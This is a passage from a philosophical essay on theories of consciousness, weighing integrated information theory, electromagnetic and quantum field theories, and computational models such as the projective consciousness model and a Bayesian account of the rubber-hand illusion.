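It is hard to see how anyone could confirm this. If a surgeon could rewire a person's brain in the same way, and compensate in the parts that control speech, the person would say that the dot moved smoothly, but the theory would imply that they were wrong. The *unfolding argument* extends this worry into a general objection to theories that make consciousness depend on wiring.

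Other predictions are easier to test. Haun and Tononi distinguish *inactive* neurons, which are silent but could fire, from *inactivated* ones, which can't. Inactive neurons can still support felt space because they still have causes and effects. But disabling the connections between neighbouring neurons should make the experience of space disappear, even if signals from the eyes continued to arrive.

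Strengthening those connections should make felt distances shrink. In a 2017 experiment, Haun, Tononi and their colleague Chen Song repeatedly flashed pairs of points at the same time, hoping to strengthen the connections between the corresponding places in the visual cortex. After this training, points that were further apart, in places not used in the training, appeared closer together than before.

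The theory predicts this result, but other theories could predict it too. Stronger connections probably also change how neurons respond to the points, and a functionalist might say that the brain estimates distance from those responses. A better test would change the connections while keeping neural activity the same. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* predicts that experience would then change even if behaviour stayed comparable. But reports are behaviour too, so experimenters would need to find a case where people's descriptions of space change while the rest of their performance does not.

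### A directed row for felt time

In the eight-unit row, signals run in both directions. If each unit sends signals to only one of its neighbours, the row becomes a *directed grid*, which *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* uses to explain why time feels as though it flows. In this grid, CDE has its cause over DE and its effect over CD. Each distinction therefore points along the row, from a "now" end to a "then" end.

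This makes precise the claim that spots point to themselves and moments point away. A spot's cause and effect cover the same units, while a moment's don't. But nobody can tell by introspection which of their neurons a cause or effect covers.

All the moments in the felt present belong to a single state of the grid. If someone hears the last few notes of a tune as a succession, the structure corresponding to that succession exists all at once. This view is closer to Husserl's retention account than to Dainton's overlap account. It also predicts, for example, that a grid with more units should support a longer felt present, and that changes in its connections could make time feel faster or slower without any change in activity.

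### A wall and a grid of logic gates

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some very simple devices would be highly conscious if the theory were true. One example is a flat grid of *logic gates* (components that switch on or off depending on their inputs), each connected to its nearest neighbours. As Barrett and colleagues explain, $\Phi$ would increase without limit as the grid got bigger, even if all the gates were off. According to the theory, $\Phi$ is the quantity of consciousness, so a big enough grid would be more conscious than a person.

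The eight-unit row gives some idea of why this happens. If the rule about gaps continues to hold, doubling the row to 16 units increases the number of distinctions from 133 to 6,746, and the number of relations among them grows even faster. The row has this structure even if nothing happens in it.

Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and suggested that Aaronson stare at a blank wall. The experience seems almost empty, but the wall still looks extended, which on Tononi's view requires a huge number of spots and relations. He thinks the parts of the brain that support this experience are themselves grids, so it shouldn't be surprising that a simple, repetitive arrangement can support a rich experience.

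This is a good reply to someone who thinks the grid can't be conscious because nothing is going on in it, but it doesn't give them a reason to think the grid is conscious. We know the wall looks extended to people because they have experiences and can tell us about them. To conclude that the gates also experience something, we need to assume that having this kind of cause-effect structure is enough for experience, which Aaronson doubts.

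Tononi could reply that Aaronson's objection rests only on an intuition, and that intuitions about unfamiliar systems are unreliable. He may be right, but if we can't rely on any judgements about which things are *not* conscious, it is much harder to find evidence against a theory of consciousness. Most of the evidence for the theory would then be its success with human brains, which differ from a grid of gates in nearly every way.

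Barrett and colleagues offer a compromise. They think high $\Phi$ needn't mean "more consciousness" in every sense, and suggest also measuring how much the contents of an experience change and how complex they are. An inactive grid scores very low on these measures, because it would experience an empty expanse in which nothing ever happened, not even the passage of time. They conclude that it has only a minimal form of consciousness, though they accept that this may still seem odd.

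Tononi and Boly would probably not welcome this defence, because they hold that every experience, even one of pure darkness and silence, must be immensely rich. If the grid's experience is minimal because it is empty and uniform, then the experience of a blank wall is minimal too. But Tononi's reply to Aaronson depended on the experience of the wall being rich.

### Power grids and real brains

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021) argue in *The integrated information theory of consciousness* that the theory has to attribute consciousness to more familiar systems, including large electrical power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. They think this is because $\Phi$ measures how efficiently a network transfers information across its whole extent. Even if the human brain does this well, it doesn't follow that doing it well is the same as being conscious.

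Tononi, Boly and colleagues reply in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022) that integrated information has nothing to do with information transfer, and that the theory allows only certain physical systems to support consciousness. The eight-unit row supports the first claim. Its distinctions depend on what the units *would* do if others were on, so the row can have 133 distinctions even when every unit is off and no message is passing along it.

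The second part is harder to assess. The exclusion postulate would probably rule out social networks, because under it two overlapping systems can't both be conscious. A social network overlaps with the brains of its members, which are presumably more irreducible than the network. A power grid contains no brains, so this argument doesn't apply to it, and the only way to find out whether it qualifies would be to do the calculation.

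Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has done this calculation for any real physical system, and argue that for most such systems it has no definite answer. The calculation requires the probability of each possible next state, given only the present state. The units in Haun and Tononi's model have such probabilities because they have no memory. A real neuron needs time to recover after firing, so whether a silent neuron fires next depends partly on how long it has been silent. If we describe neurons only as firing or silent, their present state doesn't determine the probabilities.

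A more detailed description might include how far each neuron has recovered. But the theory requires us to consider every way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, and choose the one that gives the highest value. If any of these descriptions leaves out relevant history, the calculation can't be completed. Many quantities in the brain, such as voltage, also vary continuously. The calculation starts by treating all states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity without fixed limits.

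Experimenters use other measures instead. In the best known, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied its electrical response is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. Barrett and colleagues find this encouraging, but insist that the measure is a proxy for $\Phi$ and not an approximation to it. Similarly, a country's economic output is a useful guide to its standard of living but not an estimate of it. The results are also compatible with weaker versions of the theory and arguably with some of its rivals.

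Despite this, Barrett and colleagues count the explanation of felt space as one of the theory's achievements, and say that no other major theory has developed a comparable account. They note that the explanation doesn't depend on being able to calculate $\Phi$, since in small models the connections alone determine which sets of units count. This is a fair defence of the eight-unit model. But by their own account, memory makes the cause-effect structure undefined, as well as $\Phi$. If the visual cortex has no definite cause-effect structure, the theory has nothing to identify with the experience of the sky.

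*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* concedes that working out the structure of large systems is "still computationally prohibitive". That doesn't answer the objection, because a faster computer wouldn't help if there is no definite result to compute. One possible repair is to base the calculation only on the system's present configuration. Barrett and colleagues think this would considerably change the theory's causal foundations. They also argue that the theory should describe continuous fields, since successful theories in fundamental physics do.

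### Whether a match explains why the structure is felt

Suppose these problems have solutions and the visual cortex has a cause-effect structure whose relations exactly match those of the sky. This would help explain why the sky feels *extended*, rather than like a smell or a succession of moments. Haun and Tononi can say what simpler structures would lack. If only the single units had causes and effects, nothing would join them into a larger space. If only the whole row did, the experience would be undifferentiated. If the single units and the whole row did, but no groups of units in between, the points would all lie within the whole but in no particular order.

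However, Haun and Tononi chose how to describe both the experience and the physical system. They describe the sky in terms of distinctions and relations, the same terms the theory uses for every physical system. It isn't clear that James's description of a vague vastness would match the row so well. The scrambled network shows that a system can fail to match their description of the sky, but it doesn't show that this description was the right one.

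Even a perfect match would not explain why the structure is felt at all, since a camera's records of a picture can have the same relations. Haun and Tononi would answer that the records don't causally affect one another. But if causal power determines whether a structure is felt, then the match between spatial relations can't explain why some structures are felt and others aren't. That explanation depends on the postulates, especially the step from "experience exists for itself" to "a system that supports experience makes a difference to itself". Someone could accept the first claim but deny that making a difference to oneself, however intricately, amounts to existing *for* oneself.

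Tononi and Boly take it for granted that experience exists and look for the physical structure it is identical to, rather than trying to derive experience from physics. If the two are identical, asking why the structure is felt is as confused as asking why H₂O is accompanied by water.

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* develops the comparison with chemistry at length, but the two cases differ. Given the structure of water molecules and enough physics, scientists can explain why a large number of them would flow, freeze and dissolve salt, and the molecules then account for everything about water. Given the cause-effect structure of the row, we can deduce that its distinctions connect, fuse and include one another, but not that there is anything it is like to be the row.

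A defender of the theory can say that no rival does better, and this seems correct, since computational functionalists can't deduce experience from a computation either. But the match doesn't favour either side, because a functionalist can account for the same relations. The row's 133 distinctions follow entirely from how its units work, which units are neighbours, and which units are on. A functionalist could say that a program in which neighbouring places interact in this way has all the structure that felt space requires, and that listing its subsets adds nothing.

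Haun and Tononi would insist that each experienced relation needs its own counterpart, but the functionalist can reply that the counterparts in the cause-effect structure are only a more elaborate description of the same wiring. So the disagreement is about whether a subset such as CDE, with its cause and effect, exists in its own right or is just one way of describing C, D and E.

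## Field theories: unity as a physical property of the brain

Integrated information theory looks for the unity of experience in what separate neurons can do to one another. Field theorists think this starts in the wrong place. A brain contains billions of cells, each with its own membrane, and the neurons that respond to the blue of the sky may be centimetres away from those that respond to the tractor. But the electric currents of all these cells produce one electromagnetic field, which has a value at every point in and around the brain. Field theorists suggest that a unified experience is identical with a physical field of this sort, or with a region of one. Their shared reasoning goes roughly as follows:

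1. The person on the grass has a single experience that includes the sky and the tractor.
2. If an experience is a single thing, any physical thing it is identical with must be a single thing too.
3. Neurons are separate, so a group of them is only a collection.
4. A physical field is continuous, so it is a single thing.
5. An experience is therefore more likely to be identical with a field than with a group of neurons.

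Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues favour this approach in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*. In 2025 they found 21 theories that base consciousness on physical fields, but no direct experimental test had confirmed any of them. Searle's "unified field" was a field of consciousness, and his case for it doesn't depend on electromagnetism. Premise 2 is open to doubt, because a state can represent things as unified without being a single thing itself. The first serious challenge to field theories came from experiments on animals.

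### Köhler's currents

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, published an early theory of this kind in 1920. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002), his principle of *isomorphism* was that an experience has the same structure as the brain activity underlying it. If someone sees a bird between a cloud and the grass, the brain process corresponding to the bird must come between the processes corresponding to the cloud and the grass. Henle (1984), in *A rejoinder to Pribram*, stresses that Köhler meant a functional likeness, so someone looking at a square needn't have a square patch of activity in their brain.

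In *Feldtheorie heute*, Stadler (1981) explains why Köhler thought neurons couldn't provide this structure. The visual world seems continuous in space and time, but the cortex is made of many small, separate cells, each of which either fires or doesn't. Köhler thought active neurons drive weak direct currents through the surrounding tissue, where the currents spread freely, as they would through salt water. He proposed that the pattern of these currents matches the pattern of experience.

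Stadler points out that brain tissue isn't the uniform conductor that Köhler had to assume. One could also reply that a fine enough mesh of separate cells can approximate a continuous pattern as closely as anyone likes. Stadler disagrees, partly because he doubts that the firing of one highly specialised cell could match the richness of an experience. But this objection only rules out using too few cells, so it doesn't show that a large number of separate cells would be inadequate.

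Köhler also argued that physics contains wholes of the kind that interested Gestalt psychologists. Electric charge on a metal object settles into a pattern that depends on the object's entire shape, and removing some charge from one end makes the rest rearrange. This is a good physical model of holism, but holism of this kind doesn't require a continuous medium. The National Academy of Sciences memoir counts networks of simple processors that settle into stable states as physical Gestalten in Köhler's sense, and an ordinary computer can run such a network.

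His main evidence came from illusions called *figural after-effects*. After someone stares at a circle for half a minute, another figure in the same place may seem to have shifted or changed in size or depth. Köhler expected this because a current can raise the resistance of the tissue it flows through, so later currents take a different path. Stadler adds that the effect changes smoothly near the edge of the circle, as a field would. But neighbouring neurons that tire and influence one another could also produce a smooth change. Köhler and Richard Held later recorded currents from the back of people's heads and found that the direction of flow changed in step with an object moving back and forth. This shows that currents accompany seeing, but not that how a shape looks depends on them.

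### Gold foil, wires and mica

In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tried to disrupt the currents. They reasoned that a good conductor placed in the visual cortex should divert the currents and distort what the animal sees. They laid strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and pushed gold pins into another's. Both monkeys could still make the visual discriminations they had learned before the operation. Lashley's group concluded that such currents are not important for integrating brain activity (recounted in Hunt and MacIver, 2026, *A historical review of ephaptic field research*).

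Lashley found the theory acceptable in principle, and thought that neighbouring neurons interact more outside their *synapses*, the junctions where one cell signals to another, than through them (Berlucchi and Marzi, 2024, *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*).

Roger Sperry objected to the theory, and in 1955 he and his colleagues published a harder test. They trained cats to distinguish a triangle from very similar shapes. They made many cuts through the visual cortex of some cats, and inserted tantalum wires in others to short-circuit the currents. In a companion experiment, they inserted plates of mica, an insulator, to block the currents. The cats still distinguished the shapes well, though some did a little worse than before, which damage to the tissue could explain.

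Köhler replied that metal in contact with body fluids quickly polarises. Charge collects on its surface and opposes further current, so the foil and wires may hardly have diverted the steady currents he had in mind. This is a reasonable objection to the experiments with metal, but it doesn't explain why the mica plates made so little difference. Currents could have flowed around the plates, but that would have changed the pattern of current, which Köhler thought determined how a shape looks.

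Hunt and MacIver, who also favour field theories, argue instead that the relevant fields fill the whole tissue, so Lashley's foil on the surface couldn't have removed them. That may be true of the foil, but the pins, wires and plates went into the tissue. If a field can survive all these obstacles and still function, its exact shape must matter less than Köhler supposed.

The cuts are also awkward for integrated information theory, because they must have severed many of the connections between neighbouring neurons that Haun and Tononi think produce felt space. Haun and Tononi could reply that the cats' experience of space fragmented while their ability to pick out triangles survived. Köhler could have defended his theory of currents in the same way. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer treat an animal's ability to pick out shapes as evidence of how the shapes look to it.

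Stadler calls both sets of experiments highly disputed, but they did a lot of damage to field theory. According to Wagemans (2012), many psychologists think the Gestalt school died either with its founders or after the findings of the 1950s. Some later evidence suggests that steady currents affect the brain. In a recollection published by the Pari Center, Karl Pribram describes passing direct current through the cortex of monkeys, which slowed their learning when it ran in one direction and improved it when it ran in the other. But the current may simply have changed how easily neurons fired.

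### Lehar's bubble

Steven Lehar revived isomorphism in 2003 without committing to Köhler's currents. In his *Gestalt Bubble* model, the brain builds a three-dimensional scale model of the space around the person, including their own body. Each point is either transparent or part of a coloured surface with a particular slant. Neighbouring points influence one another, so a patch of surface tends to continue in its own plane or meet another surface at a corner. When someone looks at a box, these influences build surfaces for its hidden back as well as its visible front. Lehar argued that because people see a world with depth, the brain must represent that depth explicitly, point by point.

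A model inside a skull can't be infinitely large, so Lehar compressed distance. He suggested a scale based on the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight when both point at the same object. If $r$ is the object's distance divided by the distance between the eyes, its depth in the model is

$$\rho = \pi - 2\arctan\left(\frac{1}{2r}\right)$$

This increases from 0 at the eyes to $\pi$ for an object infinitely far away, so the sky becomes a dome at a finite depth. The compression helps explain why the sides of a straight road can look parallel but seem to meet in the distance. Taken literally, though, the formula puts a cup one metre away about 98% of the way to the sky, so a realistic scale would have to compress distance more gradually.

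Lehar drew the odd conclusion that a person's real skull lies beyond the sky they see, because that sky is part of a model inside the skull. The model could explain openness in much the same way as Dennett's account, since it does not represent anything past its outer limit. It also accounts for the felt volume of the body more easily than Haun and Tononi's flat grid does.

But the whole model consists of rules for updating an array of points. A computer could follow them, and a functionalist could adopt the model unchanged. At most, Lehar's argument shows that the brain has to *represent* a solid space in full, and a long list of numbers can do that without being solid or continuous.

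### What the electromagnetic field might do

Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett have each proposed that consciousness is part of the brain's electromagnetic field. In McFadden's theory, neurons' fields reinforce one another when the neurons fire in synchrony and mostly cancel when they don't. The combined field integrates information from many neurons and influences which of them fire next. He identifies consciousness with the part of the field that can affect what a person does.

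Pockett identifies consciousness with particular three-dimensional patterns in the field. As Percy and colleagues describe her theory, the right pattern arises only when visual signals return from later processing to the top layer of the early visual areas, not when they pass forward through the cortex. They also cite her for *epiphenomenalism*, the view that conscious experiences don't cause actions.

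A simplified calculation helps show what a field adds. Treat each active patch of membrane as a point that pushes a current $I_n$ into tissue of uniform conductivity $\sigma$. At a place whose distance from each such point is $d_n$, the voltage is

$$V = \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_n \frac{I_n}{d_n}$$

Every current contributes to the voltage everywhere, so in one sense the field integrates information from the whole brain. But for a given set of currents, the contributions add up. The field of the neurons responding to the sky and the tractor is the field of the "sky" neurons plus the field of the "tractor" neurons, so it is less of a Gestalt than the charge on Köhler's metal object. Each point also has only one voltage, which many different combinations of currents could produce, so information about the whole scene is still spread over many places, as it was in the neurons.

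The brain's field is continuous, and so is the sky as we see it, but the first doesn't obviously explain the second. The neurons that respond to the smell of vanilla produce a field that is just as continuous and also takes up space, yet the smell doesn't seem spread out as the sky does. So a field theorist needs to say what is special about the field when someone sees the sky. The answer will presumably concern the field's pattern, which raises the question of whether the same pattern in something else would also produce an experience that seems spread out.

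*Ephaptic coupling* is the effect of one neuron's field on another without a synapse. Hunt and MacIver report that fields as weak as 0.5 volts per metre can alter the activity of networks in brain slices. Such a field shifts a typical neuron's voltage by roughly 0.1 millivolts, while a resting neuron may need a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. The field could still affect neurons that are already close to firing, or slightly change when a large group fires.

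In the most striking experiment Hunt and MacIver describe, slow waves of activity crossed a cut up to 0.4 mm wide, although no synapses joined the two sides. This is good evidence that fields can carry a signal over a short gap, but it doesn't show that fields coordinate areas several centimetres apart. Percy and colleagues accept that synapses have a much larger effect on how the brain works.

### Separating the field from the firing

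Hunt and Jones (2023), in *Fields or firings?*, argue that the brain's field can't be an idle by-product like the sound of a train's whistle. Changing the whistle's sound doesn't affect the engine, but applying electric or magnetic fields to someone's brain can change their experience. However, those fields also change how neurons fire, so the experiments leave open whether the experience depends on the field or on the firing.

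Percy and colleagues describe a test proposed by Pockett that would use electrodes to cancel the local field without disturbing the neurons' firing. If the experience depends on the field, cancelling the field should change the experience.

Like the rewiring that Grasso and colleagues imagined, this would be hard to check by asking the person. If every neuron fires as before, the person's reports can't change even if their experience does, so a changed report would mean that the experimenters hadn't kept the firing the same.

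McFadden can partly avoid this problem because his field acts on neurons. Experimenters could hold the firing in the visual cortex constant, cancel its field, and check whether neurons elsewhere respond differently and the person's reports change. If they do, the brain uses information carried by the field. A functionalist could still treat the field as one more way for neurons to send signals.

Percy and colleagues accept that a computer could simulate a field, at least approximately. But they say most field theories treat consciousness as non-computational, because these theories hold that the field's physical nature matters, not just the information it processes. This conflicts with computational functionalism, though the continuity of the field can't settle the disagreement, because the computer running the simulation also has a continuous electromagnetic field, with a different shape.

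Percy and colleagues also raise a problem for premise 4. An ocean wave is just the movement of water, and some physicists think fields similarly emerge from something more basic. If they do, a field may be no more a single thing than a group of neurons is. Percy and colleagues consider this an open question in physics and restrict their review to theories that can treat fields as fundamental.

### Where one experience ends

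The brain's electromagnetic field extends beyond the skull, where electrodes on the scalp can detect it, and weakens with distance without ending at any definite place. It overlaps with the fields of other people's brains and of their phones. If continuity were enough to make a field one experience, there should be a single experience that includes everyone.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, distinguish this *boundary problem* from the binding problem, which is to explain how separate activities can belong to one point of view. The boundary problem is to explain why that point of view has a sharp limit, and why it is about the size of one person's experience at one time. They credit Gregg Rosenberg with first setting out the boundary problem in detail, in 1998, and think any theory that explains binding has to solve it too.

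If we counted only the regions where the field is stronger than some threshold, the number of conscious subjects would depend on the threshold we chose, and nothing about the field determines that choice. Suppose the field's strength peaks at 10 in two places and falls to 4 between them. There are two separate regions above a threshold of 5, but only one above a threshold of 3.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the field's *topology* sets the boundary of an experience. Topological features survive stretching and bending but not cutting or joining. The Earth's magnetic field, for example, is continuous but contains a sharp division. Some of its field lines leave the Earth and return to it, others connect to the magnetic field carried by the solar wind, and a definite surface separates the two groups. Similarly, parts of the brain's field might close off into pockets, and each pocket might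 be one experience.

The proposal's formal claims are that topology can define exact boundaries without an arbitrary threshold, and that physical fields can contain them. The rest is conjecture. Nobody has shown that the brain's field forms pockets of the right size, or that they last as long as a moment of experience. Even if someone found such pockets, showing that each one was an experience would take a further argument.

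Gómez-Emilsson has since tried to connect the pockets to neural activity. Qualia Computing's *From Neural Activity to Field Topology* describes simulations of *oscillators*, units that repeat a cycle and pull one another into or out of step. In a standard model of this kind, the position $\theta_i$ of each oscillator in its cycle changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j K(d_{ij})\,\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

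Here $\omega_i$ is the oscillator's own speed, and the *coupling kernel* $K$ gives the strength of the pull between two oscillators a distance $d_{ij}$ apart. If $K$ is positive at every distance, the whole system tends to synchronise. If it is negative for close neighbours and positive slightly further out, competing clusters form. Gómez-Emilsson suggests that the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT synchronises the whole system, which would explain why its users report that internal divisions dissolve, and that DMT produces competing clusters, which would explain why its users report meeting other beings.

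He describes these ideas as new and in need of validation. The simulations show that a small change in coupling can reorganise a whole system. But they run on ordinary computers, and they don't show that the brain's field forms pockets or that a pocket with fewer internal divisions would feel more unified.

A closed pocket also wouldn't by itself explain why experience feels open. The pocket has a surface around it, and field theorists still need to explain why the person doesn't experience that surface as an edge. They can give Lehar's answer, but it would work equally well for a group of neurons or a program that can represent only a limited amount.

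### Quantum states as wholes

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that nothing in classical physics can turn separate neurons into one experience, so he turns to quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a *superposition*, a combination of different states. Suppose two neurons could each be silent (0) or firing (1), and were together in the state

$$|\psi\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|00\rangle + |11\rangle\big)$$

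We can't get this state by giving each neuron a state of its own. If the first neuron were in the state $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$ and the second in $c|0\rangle + d|1\rangle$, the pair would be in the state

$$ac|00\rangle + ad|01\rangle + bc|10\rangle + bd|11\rangle$$

To remove $|01\rangle$, we have to set $a$ or $d$ to zero. But that also removes $|00\rangle$ or $|11\rangle$, and we need both. So the neurons are *entangled*: the state of the pair isn't fixed by separate states of its members. Entanglement is a better physical model of strong holism than an electromagnetic field whose contributions add up. Pearce proposes that neurons responding to different features of a scene enter a shared superposition, and that experiencing the features together consists in being in that superposition.

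The usual objection is *decoherence*. Ions and water molecules constantly collide in the brain, which entangles neurons with their surroundings. The neurons themselves then no longer show the effects that distinguish a superposition from an ordinary mixture of possibilities. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about $10^{-20}$ seconds. For *microtubules*, tiny tubes inside cells that are central to some other quantum theories, he calculated about $10^{-13}$ seconds. The brain processes involved in thought and perception take roughly $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds, at least ten billion times as long.

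Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied that, under different assumptions, superpositions in microtubules would last $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. That narrows the gap considerably, but it doesn't help Pearce's proposal, which concerns superpositions of whole neurons.

Pearce accepts that these superpositions are extremely brief, but he thinks experience consists of a rapid succession of them, so none has to last as long as a thought. He also suggests looking for their interference effects in networks of cultured neurons, which makes the proposal testable in principle. But light travels about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ metres in $10^{-20}$ seconds, much less than the width of an atom. Neurons centimetres apart can't influence one another in that time, so it is hard to see how each new superposition could come to join the sky to the tractor.

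Decoherence also spreads entanglement instead of simply destroying it. The neurons become entangled with the fluid around them, and eventually with things outside the head. If entanglement alone made things part of one experience, the boundary problem would return.

Even if experimenters found the superpositions, this would only show that the brain has a physical state that is unified in a way that a collection of separate neurons isn't. It wouldn't explain why that state is an experience. Pearce answers by assuming that the physical world is made of experience, so superposition only has to join tiny experiences into a larger one. This leaves less to explain, but it requires accepting that the ions in a neuron have experiences.

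## Computational models of felt space, the body and unity

Proponents of integrated information theory and of field theories look for something physical in the brain that has the structure of experience. Computational functionalists instead need a computation that produces the layout of experience, and ideally an explanation of why a brain would perform it. Nobody has written one program that accounts for openness, bodily extent and unity together, but researchers have proposed models that bear on each of them.

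### Giving infinity a place in the view

Someone standing between the rails of a long, straight railway sees them converge towards a point on the horizon. In ordinary Euclidean geometry, parallel lines never meet, and space has no horizon and no point that counts as "here". Williford, Bennequin and colleagues (2018), in *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood*, argue from these differences that the field of consciousness can't have the same geometry as the space around the body. They think it has the structure of three-dimensional *projective geometry*, which adds points at infinity where parallel lines meet. This is the core of the *projective consciousness model*, which David Rudrauf and his collaborators introduced in 2017 in *A mathematical model of embodied consciousness*.

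*Homogeneous coordinates* let us calculate with points at infinity by describing a place with four numbers instead of three. The place $(x, y, z)$ becomes $(x, y, z, 1)$, and only the ratios between the numbers matter, so $(2, 4, 6, 2)$ is the same place as $(1, 2, 3, 1)$. Dividing the first three numbers by the fourth recovers the ordinary coordinates. If the fourth number is 0, we can't divide by it, and the four numbers stand for a point at infinity in a particular direction.

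A *projective transformation* multiplies the four numbers by a 4 × 4 matrix whose effect can be reversed. Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2025), in *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space*, use one that turns positions around an agent into positions in its view:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&\gamma&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\\\gamma z+1\end{pmatrix}$$

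Here $z$ is the distance straight ahead, and the positive number $\gamma$ controls how strongly the view compresses distance. Dividing by the fourth number gives the position in the view:

$$(x',\,y',\,z')=\frac{1}{1+\gamma z}\,(x,\,y,\,z)$$

Suppose the rails are 1.5 metres apart, the person's eyes are 1.6 metres above them, and $\gamma$ is 0.1 per metre. The rails then have these positions in the view:

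| Distance ahead (m) | Gap between the rails | Distance of the rails below eye level | Depth in the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 990 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 9.9 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last row needs no infinitely large numbers. Both rails point in the direction $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, which the matrix turns into $(0, 0, 1, 0.1)$. Dividing by 0.1 gives $(0, 0, 10)$, a definite place straight ahead at eye level. Every other forward direction also maps to a depth of 10, so an endless landscape fits into a view of limited depth.

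Lehar's model also put the infinitely distant sky at a finite depth. The projective model adds an account of what happens when the person moves. If they walk 90 metres along the track, the calculation subtracts 90 times the fourth number from $z$. That number is 1 for a sleeper on the track, which gets 90 metres closer, and 0 for the point where the rails meet, which stays where it is. The person can never get nearer to the limit of the view, and nothing they could do or imagine doing would show them its far side.

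This helps explain why the limit doesn't function as an edge. But a painted backdrop on wheels that always kept its distance would be just as unreachable and might still look like a backdrop. To explain why the horizon doesn't seem like a barrier, the model also has to rely on the person's interpretation of it, such as their expectation that more landscape will appear as they walk.

Williford and colleagues also use the geometry to explain why people can't find the point they are looking from. Every set of four numbers stands for a place or a direction except $(0, 0, 0, 0)$. This is the origin from which the view is projected, and it doesn't appear in the view. So the field has no visible near end, even though everything in it seems arranged around a point somewhere behind the eyes.

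The formula gives odd results for things behind the person. An object 10 metres behind them has a fourth number of 0, so the formula sends it to infinity. A tractor 20 metres behind them lands at a depth of 20, beyond the sky and upside down. Williford and colleagues include a picture of this region, which they call the "anti-space". A program could avoid the problem by turning the view around before working out where the tractor is, but then distant things in front would land in the anti-space. It could instead compress distance equally in every direction, but this would bend some straight lines, which projective transformations never do.

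This matters because openness belongs to the whole phenomenal field, including the sounds behind the person's head. Williford and colleagues say that people normally feel no break between the boundary of the visual field and the surrounding space that their other senses reveal. This plausibly describes how sight can have a limit while experience doesn't seem to, but a single fixed view of this sort doesn't produce that continuity. The model would need several views, or one that the brain constantly adjusts.

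The model's best evidence concerns apparent size. The Moon looks bigger near the horizon than high in the sky. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023), in *The Projective Consciousness Model*, report that people's estimates in virtual reality matched the model's prediction of how the Moon's apparent size would change with its height. This supports the idea that the brain adjusts how it compresses distance, but it isn't evidence about openness. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also acknowledge that visual space may not follow simple linear perspective, and that the model would need more mechanisms to capture many details of vision.

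### Deciding that a hand is one's own

In the *rubber-hand illusion*, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hand, hidden from view, receives matching strokes. After a while, most people start to feel the strokes on the rubber hand and to feel that the hand is theirs. This suggests that the brain works out which things are part of the body. If it does, a computational model should be able to predict which things it will include.

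Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, tested such a model on 15 people who reliably experienced the illusion. Each person's right hand lay 15 cm below a rubber one. Robots tapped both hands six times over 12 seconds, either together or with one hand ahead by 150, 300 or 500 milliseconds. Participants wore augmented-reality glasses that varied the visual noise by giving each pixel a 0%, 30% or 50% chance of turning white from one frame to the next. After the taps, they said whether the rubber hand had felt like their own.

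When the taps were simultaneous, people said yes on about 94% of trials, however noisy the view was. When the taps were 500 milliseconds apart, they said yes on 10% to 13% of trials with a clear view and 26% to 29% with the noisiest view.

In the model, the brain estimates the gap between seeing a tap and feeling one, then asks whether both came from the same event on the same hand. Its inputs are the measured gap $x$, how noisy that measurement is ($\sigma$), and how likely a common cause seemed beforehand ($p$). If there is one cause, the true gap is zero, and any measured gap comes from noise. If there are two causes, the true gap varies as well, and Chancel and colleagues assume that people know roughly how much ($\sigma_s$ = 348 milliseconds, the actual spread in the experiment). The odds of a common cause are then

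$$\frac{P(\text{one cause}\mid x)}{P(\text{two causes}\mid x)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{N(x;\,0,\,\sigma^2)}{N(x;\,0,\,\sigma^2+\sigma_s^2)}$$

where $N(x;\,0,\,v)$ is the height at $x$ of a bell curve centred on zero with variance $v$.

On average, the best-fitting value of $p$ was 0.80. The best-fitting $\sigma$ was 116 milliseconds with a clear view and 178 with the noisiest one. With these values, the probability of a common cause is as follows:

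| Measured gap | Clear view | Noisiest view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 93% | 90% |
| 200 ms | 77% | 84% |
| 400 ms | 6% | 54% |

A gap of 400 milliseconds between the seen and felt taps is strong evidence that they have different causes when the view is clear, but it could easily be a measurement error when the view is noisy. The model outputs "yes" whenever a common cause is more likely than not, which is the case for gaps of up to about 275 milliseconds with a clear view and about 417 with the noisiest one.

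Chancel and colleagues compared the Bayesian model with a simpler one in which each person accepts gaps up to a fixed size, however noisy the view is. The Bayesian model fitted slightly better. Its fit averaged 0.62, against 0.60 for the simpler model, on a measure where 1 is perfect. It also led by 65 points in total on another standard measure (95% interval 17 to 116). The participants could also have learned a separate cut-off for each level of noise. Chancel and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they mixed the levels together and gave no feedback.

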